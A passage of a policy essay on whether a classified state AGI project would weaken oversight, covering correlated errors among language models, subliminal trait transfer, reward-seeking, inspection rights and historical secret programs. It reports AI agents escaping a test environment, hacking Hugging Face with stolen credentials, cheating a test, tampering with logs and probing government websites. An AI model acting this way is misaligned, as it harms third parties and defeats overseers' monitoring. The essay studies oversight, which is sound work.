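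John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They studied 27 versions of a program that people at two universities had written from the same specification. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) summarises the results, reporting that each version was extremely reliable but that several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

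Supporters of N-version programming objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers said that some accounts of their work were inaccurate and that they had tested only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. Rejecting that hypothesis means that engineers who multiply the separate failure rates will underestimate the chance that the versions fail together, though extra versions may still be useful.

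Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures are extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently. To confirm that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run them for about a billion hours. Capture of a state would also be rare, so ten years without an incident at three AI companies would be little evidence of how often all three might fail at once.

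AI-written programs also fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 12 models wrote solutions to 224 problems. Majority voting produced less than half the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently, and no combination of models outperformed the best single model. However, programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same model.

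*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which voting among three AI-written versions cut the average number of failures by two thirds, from about 387 to 131. But it warns that buying from different companies is weak evidence of independence. The companies train on overlapping public data, sometimes start from the same base model, and check their work against the same tests.

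### How alike the mistakes of AI models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much errors overlap across more than 350 models. For multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly, it measured how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. This excludes the many questions on which good models agree because they are right.

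| | 71 models, 14,042 questions | 349 models, 12,032 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, if models erred at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, as measured | 60% | 42% |
| Extra agreement if one company made both models | 2 points | 7 points |

The last row is the most relevant to nationalization. Two models from the same company were more alike, but the increase was small compared with how alike all the models already were. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

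Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market to see how such overlap could affect applicants. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had chosen at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have had no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 percent had none. Some of that agreement was presumably correct, because some applicants are unsuited to a job, but an applicant whom the models had misjudged would have had few other employers to try.

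In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a stricter measure. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance. The measure divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In a simple version, if these models matched on 91 percent of questions, they would score (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was.

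The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in the same group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues up to AGI, using three separate developers would give a government the least variety when it most needed it.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model was clearly better. A government that asked one company's AI to audit another's might therefore get the most lenient verdict when both AIs shared a fault.

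In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones. The stronger models improved more when they and the weaker models had started out making different mistakes. So a second developer whose models really differ from the first developer's could contribute something that copies of the first developer's models could not.

These findings all concern exam questions and models from 2025 or earlier, and Goel and colleagues could not establish why the errors converge. Models can also give the same wrong answers without having the same aims.

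### Averages, votes and lone dissenters

Two studies from late 2026 help to show what several correlated systems are worth in practice. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), researchers asked small models to estimate unknown quantities. Errors by different models had a correlation of 0.591, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If *n* estimates have correlation *r*, averaging them is as good as averaging

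*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. Thirty estimates from different models were therefore worth only 1.65 independent ones, and thirty from a single model were typically worth 1.08. By the same formula, three different models would be worth about 1.4. Adding more of them would never bring the total above 1.7.

A government could investigate whenever one of its AI advisers disagreed with the others, instead of averaging their answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives some idea of how well that might work. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. But on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

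All the models failed together on fewer than two questions in a hundred, but a vote among them gave the wrong answer on nearly sixteen. At least one model almost always had the correct answer, but there was no simple way to tell which. An official with three AI systems could be in the same position. Two might rate a rise in data-centre spending as justified and the third as unjustified. If she goes with the majority, she gains nothing from having the third system. It helps her only if she has staff who can check the spending themselves.

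### Traits that pass from one model to another

Wrong aims, as well as wrong answers, could spread between systems. The misalignment cycle that worries Pistillo and colleagues depends on one model passing a fault to its successor through training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning.

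*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the design. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats. A person reading the training data would see nothing wrong, so the kind of check that worked for Lamerton and Roger could fail here.

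Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required teacher and student to share a base model, the general model from which developers make more specialised ones. If that holds, a second developer with its own base model would be largely safe from traits in the first developer's systems. Later research has mostly supported their finding, with some exceptions.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two student models trained on the same million lists from a Qwen model that favored cats. The student built on Qwen then named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. The student built on Llama named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a skill, counting the letters in words. A student on the teacher's base model improved by as much as 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8 percent.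 A student on a different base model scored 9.5 percent, about the same as the 9.3 percent scored by a student whose teacher had never learned to count letters. Direct training brought that different base model to 80.9 percent, so it was capable of learning the task.

One likely reason for the difference is that the trait depends partly on how a particular model represents things internally. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) extracted an internal pattern associated with each trait and found that it fitted the same model's text better than another model's.

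However, using a different base model does not give complete protection. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), traits passed in both directions between two small models with different designs but similar ways of splitting text into pieces. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits crossed between model families through ordinary language. This is a more realistic worry than transfer through lists of numbers, because companies train on a great deal of text written by other companies' models.

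The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a technique that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If that is right, a laboratory could avoid much of the problem by training its models differently. A liking for cats is also very different from a lasting drive to gain power, so these experiments show that a fault could spread between models this way, but not that a dangerous one would.

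### Training pressures that laboratories share

Developers who never shared data could still produce the same fault if their training methods encouraged it. All the leading companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more common. Anything that happens to accompany success can also become more common.

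Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait spreads through a population. Suppose 10 percent of a model's attempts at a task involve an unwanted habit, and these attempts succeed 50 percent of the time, while the others succeed 40 percent of the time. If training favours attempts in proportion to their success, the habit will appear in about 12 percent of attempts after one round. If it keeps its advantage, it will appear in about half of them after ten rounds, although nobody meant to reward it. When Soubki and colleagues trained real language models, their estimates closely matched how the traits changed.

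Teun van der Weij and colleagues address the same question in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), which had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can treat the cause of a misaligned trait.

One such pressure may favour models that seek whatever the grader will reward, regardless of what the user or developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers from Apollo and OpenAI, argues that this strategy earns high marks under almost any grading scheme. Every company that relies on reinforcement learning could therefore face the same pressure, much as three pumps can depend on one power line.

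The researchers tested the idea on versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) ran the same test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model does not refute the result for o3, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning produces the same fault in every model. If some training runs produce reward-seeking models and others don't, a country with several developers is more likely to have at least one sound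 model.

### How much protection a second developer adds

A second developer seems to add protection, though much less than a fully independent one would. In the programming experiments, different models together achieved less than half of the improvement expected if their failures were independent. This is closer to the worked comparison in which three projects share half of their risk than to the one in which their failures are independent. The match is loose because researchers have measured how often models give the same wrong answers, but not how often developers produce models with the same wrong aims.

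The loss is much greater when every system descends from one model. In the estimation experiment, asking the same model again added almost nothing, and hidden traits passed most strongly between models with the same base model.

The experiments suggest that variety among AI models depends more on the number of base models, and the data and methods behind them, than on the number of companies. Three companies that all adapted the same free model would offer little variety. A state project could offer more if it trained two base models separately, with different data and staff. The leading American companies train their own base models, so together they offer more variety than a state project that put all its computing power into one.

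None of these experiments involved a whole institution, and nobody has tested for a year whether the staff of a working ministry would notice a subtly misaligned AI adviser, whether they would tell anyone, or whether their superiors would act on it. The AI inspector in the audits lost nothing by reporting a fault, but an official who reported one in her country's only AGI project would be casting doubt on a system her superiors relied on. She would probably also need their permission to examine it.

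## Law and practice: who can inspect a company's models and a classified project's

An inspector can protect a state from a misaligned system only if she sees the fault and then either stops the system or tells someone who can. Several incidents at American AI companies in 2026 show what different people could see and stop. No classified AGI project exists for comparison, but US secrecy law already determines much about who could inspect one.

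The most serious incident involved AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out many steps on their own. In July, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model involved was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

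Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, helped to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Greenblatt writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had worked out how to cheat on a hacking test. They then spent days trying to trick the program that scored the test, and also tried to tamper with the logs.

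At least a week passed before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agents were cheating on a test, and nothing suggests that they were after lasting power. Still, an unreleased model did serious harm, and people outside the company that developed it were the first to raise the alarm.

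### How a government keeps a secret

A company keeps its secrets mostly through contracts. An employee who leaks can lose her job and face a lawsuit. A government can also prosecute leakers, and leaking defence secrets can lead to up to ten years in prison. Reading classified information requires a security clearance and a reason to know that particular secret.

The secretaries of defence and energy can each set up special access programs for the government's most sensitive work. Officials keep a list of the people who may know about a program, and a top secret clearance alone isn't enough to get access. They can also hide the program's existence.

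The Atomic Energy Act has a stricter rule for "restricted data," which covers the design and use of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. Most secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. AI research isn't restricted data, but a model trained on weapon designs might contain some, and its inspectors would then need a nuclear clearance.

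A 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. That would help someone who already knew about a faulty model and could challenge the decision to classify information about it, but it would do little for people who had never heard of the model.

### The project's own staff

Employees see far more than anyone else, but they still miss things. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that models had stopped answering a cybersecurity test properly in the spring.

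When employees notice something, managers can ignore them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a newspaper report that OpenAI's staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives pressed for faster testing. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and some thought training should stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

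Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says the company told him, only in conversation, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email, which she could still do because IT staff had not removed her old access.

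OpenAI says that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, so an outsider can't tell who is right. Whatever the reason for the firings, they could discourage colleagues from talking to evaluators, as the three said they feared.

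California has protected some of these employees since its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in 2026. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praises the law for giving staff a secure way to report concerns and for making companies post employees' rights. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not protect an engineer who came across a hidden aim while fixing a data pipeline.

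Staff with clearances also have legal channels for reporting concerns. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general, an official who investigates the agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. A researcher's concern that a model was hiding its abilities could therefore reach Congress in three weeks.

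In practice, it could take longer. A difference of opinion about policy doesn't count as an urgent concern, and a manager could describe a concern about an ambiguous safety test that way. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about one of President Trump's phone calls urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back for weeks because Justice Department lawyers advised him that it did not qualify as an urgent concern.

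A researcher's legal protection as a whistleblower would depend on which agency ran the project. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most federal employees but excludes the CIA, the NSA and several other agencies. The president can also exclude any unit whose main function is foreign intelligence. Other rules forbid intelligence agencies to retaliate, but their employees generally can't sue and have to rely on reviews inside the executive branch. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes stronger protection for a state project because current law protects employees who report a danger only if the danger meets a high bar.

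Her managers could also take away her clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. A dismissed OpenAI researcher can apply to Anthropic, but a researcher who lost her clearance would be shut out of the country's only AGI project. Korbak and his colleagues published a four-page letter within about a week of the first news of their firing. If they had worked on a classified project, they would have had to submit the letter to the government for review first.

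### Rival developers

American companies have no right to examine each other's unreleased models. They can test the models a rival sells, read what it publishes and hire away its staff. If companies keep their strongest systems for internal use, as some of Mills's sources were discussing, those tests will cover only weaker ones.

Other companies still helped in 2026. Hugging Face noticed the break-in because it was the victim. After OpenAI's disclosure, several competing labs reported similar incidents, according to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). The disclosure apparently prompted them to look through their records, or at least to publish what they had found.

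A state project that absorbed the leading labs would remove these rivals even if it published everything it did. If smaller private labs survived, ordinary classification wouldn't silence them, because it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A small lab that discovered a dangerous flaw in its own model could announce it, and the state project's engineers could check whether their model had the same flaw. Congress could prevent such announcements by extending the rule for restricted data to AI, which would make the lab's own discovery a state secret.

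### Outside evaluators

OpenAI let two METR employees and Greenblatt work on its premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI chose the investigators and limited the scope to the week of July 7 to 13. It also removed some information from their report, though METR says none of it mattered to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigators learned a great deal, but they could not have insisted on more time or made OpenAI switch anything off.

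Other researchers found evidence without being invited to look for it. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched public web archives for traces of AI agents and found that agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on June 17. The agents were apparently trying to answer a question from a published test of web research: which of four states had the most school counsellors per student who reported racial harassment. At one point they added code to a request, a basic hacking technique that might have made the site's database ignore its filters, but it failed.

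More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggested a link to OpenAI. The researchers told the department about the attempt on September 25, 100 days after it happened. The department found no damage, and the researchers found no case of agents obtaining private data.

OpenAI's own review also found visits to two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and to Census Bureau data. The visits took place over the summer without the company's knowledge, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026). Outsiders found more of the agents' activity.

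The outsiders succeeded because the agents had sent their requests through a Portuguese web archive that keeps public records. Agents confined to a military network would leave no records there. If a classified project let its agents onto the internet, researchers might find traces but have trouble working out whose agents had left them, and the government would not have to confirm a guess.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, signed by President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, gives outside evaluators a regular role at the companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an independent external auditor to check its internal controls, and a committee of its board is to evaluate the auditor's reports. The steps are voluntary. Trump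 called the accord morally binding, but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. An auditor who found a misaligned model would therefore report it to the directors of the company paying her.

Some government institutes test models too. The UK's AISI found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorized actions online, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. But AISI can't order an American company to withdraw a model.

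Outside evaluators could work in a classified state project if they had clearances, which can take many months to get. Officials would choose which evaluators to admit, and those evaluators could publish only what officials approved. A cleared team with a year of full access might well find more than METR could in six days, but the public might never hear of findings that officials disliked.

### Legislators

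Congressional committees can demand documents from an AI company and question its executives on almost any subject. Congress can also pass laws that restrict what companies build, but by the end of September 2026 it was deadlocked over AI and Trump opposed new federal legislation, so in practice legislators could do little to stop a company.

California's legislature has gone further with SB 53. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it requires developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

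The largest developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This matters here because the Hugging Face incident involved an internal model. The incident reports go to the same office, and the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts both the summaries and the reports from public records requests.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have used enough computing power by late January 2026 to fall under the law, though newer models have probably brought in other companies. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a failed attempt to hack an education website would probably not count. The attorney general can seek fines but can't use the law to shut a model down. California could not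 apply the law to a federal project, because states generally can't regulate the federal government's own work.

By law, the defense secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress at least 30 days before starting a special access program in the Defense Department, and must report to them on it every year. But if he decides that including some information in the report would harm national security, he can restrict that information to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee, eight people in all. Similar rules cover the Energy Department's nuclear defence programs, though an AI project there might fall outside them unless Congress extended the rules.

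A different rule would apply if the project's AI secretly sabotaged Chinese data centres, as Harris and Harris would like. The president must report covert action abroad to the intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances may limit the report to eight congressional leaders.

A legislator in such a small group may be unable to judge what she hears. After a secret briefing on surveillance in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he could not evaluate the program because he was not a technician or a lawyer and could not consult his staff. A senator told that the country's only AGI had given odd answers in three tests out of 400 would have much the same difficulty.

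Fewer legislators would know what was happening inside a classified project, but Congress as a whole would have more power over it than over a private lab, because the project would need money from Congress every year. A committee could halt the project by refusing to pay for the next training run, whereas a private lab can raise the money from investors.

### Courts

A person harmed by a company's AI can sue. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. An advocacy group and a law firm filed it in San Francisco under California's computer fraud law, and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs' lawyers could obtain internal records and question engineers under oath. A court can also order a company to stop doing something, though usually long after the event.

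A lawsuit against a classified project might fail at the start, because the plaintiffs have to show that the government probably harmed them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their messages. A citizen who suspected that an AI was slanting a ministry's decisions would have even less evidence of harm.

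Even with a good case, the plaintiffs might never get the evidence, because the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold it from a court. To claim the privilege, the head of the department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. If the judge finds a reasonable danger that disclosure would reveal military secrets, the plaintiffs can't have the evidence, however badly they need it, and they may then have to drop the case.

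The Supreme Court laid down this procedure in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after a military plane crashed while testing secret equipment. Three widows asked for the accident report, and the Air Force refused. The court upheld the refusal without reading the report. Almost half a century later, a daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy. It described poor maintenance, and the families argued that it had never contained any secrets. Officials could use the privilege in the same way to hide a fault in an AI system, even if they believed they were protecting the country.

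### The press

Reporters have no right to enter an AI company, so they depend on leaks, documents and traces the company's models leave on the internet. These sources still revealed a good deal in 2026. On September 7, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents had turned the site into a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Three days later, Reuters reported in *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), citing six independent investigations, that agents had posted unauthorized messages on more than ten other undisclosed sites, in ways that did not amount to hacking.

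Newspapers can't stop a training run, but their coverage may make a company more careful. On September 28, after three weeks of such stories, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The stories may not have been the reason, since the company was also reviewing its agents' behaviour itself.

The government can rarely stop a newspaper from printing a secret, as the Supreme Court confirmed in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, but it can prosecute the source. The people who talked to Mills about unreleased models risked their careers, but they could go to prison for telling her the same things about a classified project. Some officials leak anyway, and VandeHei's account of the NSA's dealings with the labs came from unnamed sources. But the people most likely to understand a subtle fault are a few dozen researchers with clearances, and investigators could quickly work out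 which of them had talked.

### Foreign governments

Other countries have some power over American companies that want to do business there. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission test general-purpose models on the European market and demand documents about them. The Act does not apply to AI systems that a government uses only for defence or national security, so a military project could be entirely exempt.

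A government may not get a prompt warning from an AI company, even if the company has customers in its country. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox. A few days later, the company published a list of incidents that didn't include this one.

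If the agent had come from a classified American project, officials in Washington might never have admitted it, because it would have looked like espionage against an ally. They could brief a few close allies in secret. The Atomic Energy Act lets the United States share nuclear weapons information with friendly countries under formal agreements, and the United States has had such an agreement with Britain since 1958. British experts could inspect an American AGI under a similar agreement, while Australia or Germany might know nothing about it.

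China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Trump said he did not want to cooperate too much, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Chinese spies might discover a fault in the American system before most Americans did, but the spies would have little reason to report it if their government could exploit it.

### What government inspectors could add

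A government also has powers that outside evaluators at private companies lack. An inspector general has a legal right to the agency's records, and a company can't dismiss her or end her visit after six days. If VandeHei's report about the NSA is right, government inspectors have already stopped models that METR could have described but had no power to stop.

The nuclear industry shows how this can work without government ownership. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, most of which belong to private companies. The inspectors can go anywhere in the plant and examine anything, and the commission can order a plant to shut down.

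Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites. Its staff have clearances, and it publishes safety recommendations that the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. The board can't order a site to close, but it shows that a classified program can have inspectors who don't answer to the agency running it and who tell the public what they find.

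Vetting and counterintelligence would help against spies and saboteurs, including anyone trying to alter a model's aims. But the monitoring this requires could also deter whistleblowers, because an employee contacting a reporter looks much like one contacting a foreign agent. And if the project used its own AI to monitor staff, a misaligned system would be the first to learn which researchers had doubts about it.

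Government inspectors are also only as independent as the president allows. The defence secretary can block an inspector general's investigation to protect national security, though he has to tell Congress. In January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Unlike a company, a president who was pleased with the project's AGI could fire an inspector general for reporting its faults.

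### What would be lost, kept and gained

| Inspector | At a private company in late 2026 | In a classified state project | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | See most of the work and can speak out at the risk of their jobs | See most of the work but may tell only people with clearances | Kept, but weaker |
| Rival developers | Can test released models | Gone if the project absorbs them | Lost |
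| Outside evaluators | Enter by invitation or study public traces | Enter only if officials choose and clear them | Mostly lost |
| Legislators | Can demand documents but have passed no federal law to stop a model | A few may know the details, but Congress controls the money | Weaker sight, stronger brake |
| Courts | Can obtain records and order a company to stop | May never see the evidence | Mostly lost |
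| Press | Relies on leaks that can cost sources their jobs | Relies on leaks that can send sources to prison | Kept, but much weaker |
| Foreign governments | Can regulate what companies sell in their countries | Know only what Washington tells them or their spies find | Mostly lost, except for close allies |
| Inspectors general | Have no general right to inspect a private lab | Have a legal right to records, but the president can fire them | Gained |

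Most of these losses come from secrecy, not state ownership. Private contractors such as Lockheed Martin work on special access programs. If OpenAI did its research under a similar government contract, officials could classify that work without buying a share. Courts, reporters and foreign governments would then lose almost as much as they would in a state project.

A publicly owned project that classified only its weights and its most dangerous results could receive more scrutiny than the companies do. Citizens could request its records under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not apply to private firms, and inspectors general could examine it. Outside scientists could study its models much as Kokotajlo suggests.

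Openness would not bring back rival labs, because merging the labs eliminates the rivals no matter who owns the result. Officials could keep a state project fairly open, but if they had created it to beat China, they would have a strong reason to classify it.

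## The historical record: secret state programs, spies and coups

A classified AGI project would have no close precedent, but governments have run large secret programs. Official inquiries and historians have worked out what people inside several of them knew, whom they told and what happened next. These cases show how a fault can stay hidden for years, but not how often secret programs fail, because investigators pay most attention to programs that went badly. The US Navy's reactors show that a secret program can also be very safe.

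### The Manhattan Project

At its peak in 1944, the Manhattan Project employed roughly 125,000 people, most of whom did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, divided the work into compartments so that each person would know only what their own job required.

At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, this secrecy put the workers in danger. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that they were storing uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place, especially in water, could start a chain reaction. After a visiting scientist noticed the danger, Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, sent Feynman to explain the physics, which the Army had wanted to keep from the plant. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless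 he could explain it.

The project's physicists dealt well with a much larger possible danger. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested to a small group of them that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. In a fuller report finished in 1946, Teller and two colleagues found that the air would always lose more energy than it gained. It would lose about 1.6 times as much even at the worst temperature they considered, which no planned bomb could reach. They still recommended more work on the question, although by then the United States had exploded several bombs.

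The physicists took the danger seriously and got the answer right, which counts in favour of a secret project. But a few people decided for everyone how much risk was acceptable. The physicists could also calculate the answer from known physics, whereas nobody can calculate whether an AI system will pursue the aims its makers intended.

Eight years later, American bomb designers expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, called Castle Bravo, to release as much energy as about 6 million tons of TNT. It released the equivalent of 15 million tons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The government had founded a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos, but nobody at either laboratory corrected the assumption in time. The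 two laboratories still review each other's assessments of the country's warheads. A state AI project could likewise contain two rival teams, but rivals can share a false belief, as the lithium error shows.

Groves hid the project from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union. The War Department buried the money in its general budget. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating waste in war production, began asking about the project's plants. He stopped when Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to. According to the government's official history, *The New World* by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, officials briefed seven congressional leaders in 1944 because the project needed more money. Truman got his first full briefing in April 1945, almost two weeks after becoming president.

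By then, Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on the bomb for years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the design at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, who was 19, each gave Soviet agents a detailed description of it. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos in 2019, more than 70 years after he had worked there. The Manhattan Project vetted its staff, read their mail and sent undercover agents among them, but Stalin still learned more about the project than a US senator did. This weakens the argument, made by supporters of a state AGI project, that a government could vet its researchers and keep thieves out.

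Some of the scientists also tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 seven of them in Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote a report recommending that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. They predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. Franck took the report to Washington and left it with an assistant after Stimson's office told him the secretary was away. Franck's superior had attached a note saying what he thought the report had missed. A few days later, a panel of four senior scientists advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

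In July the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had been given detailed surrender terms and had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, as the rules required. His laboratory's managers passed it to Groves, who kept it until August 1 and then sent it to Stimson's office. Truman had not seen the petition when the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6. When Szilard wanted to publish it afterwards, the Army told him it was secret.

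An opinion article in Common Dreams says that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent. That's roughly right, although Franck and Szilard could write down their objections, and some officials did read them. But each document had to pass through people who wanted the project to go ahead. Truman might well have rejected Szilard's petition even if he had read it. Still, a researcher who thought the country's only AGI was hiding something would have to send her warning along much the same route, and a two-week delay could matter a great deal.

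### Faults that officials kept from the people at risk

The operators of the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not understand a flaw that their reactor's designers had known about for more than two years. Control rods slow a reactor down by absorbing neutrons. In the Soviet RBMK design, each rod had graphite hanging beneath it. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor and sped up the reaction there. Lowering the rods in an emergency shutdown could therefore speed up the reaction for a few seconds.

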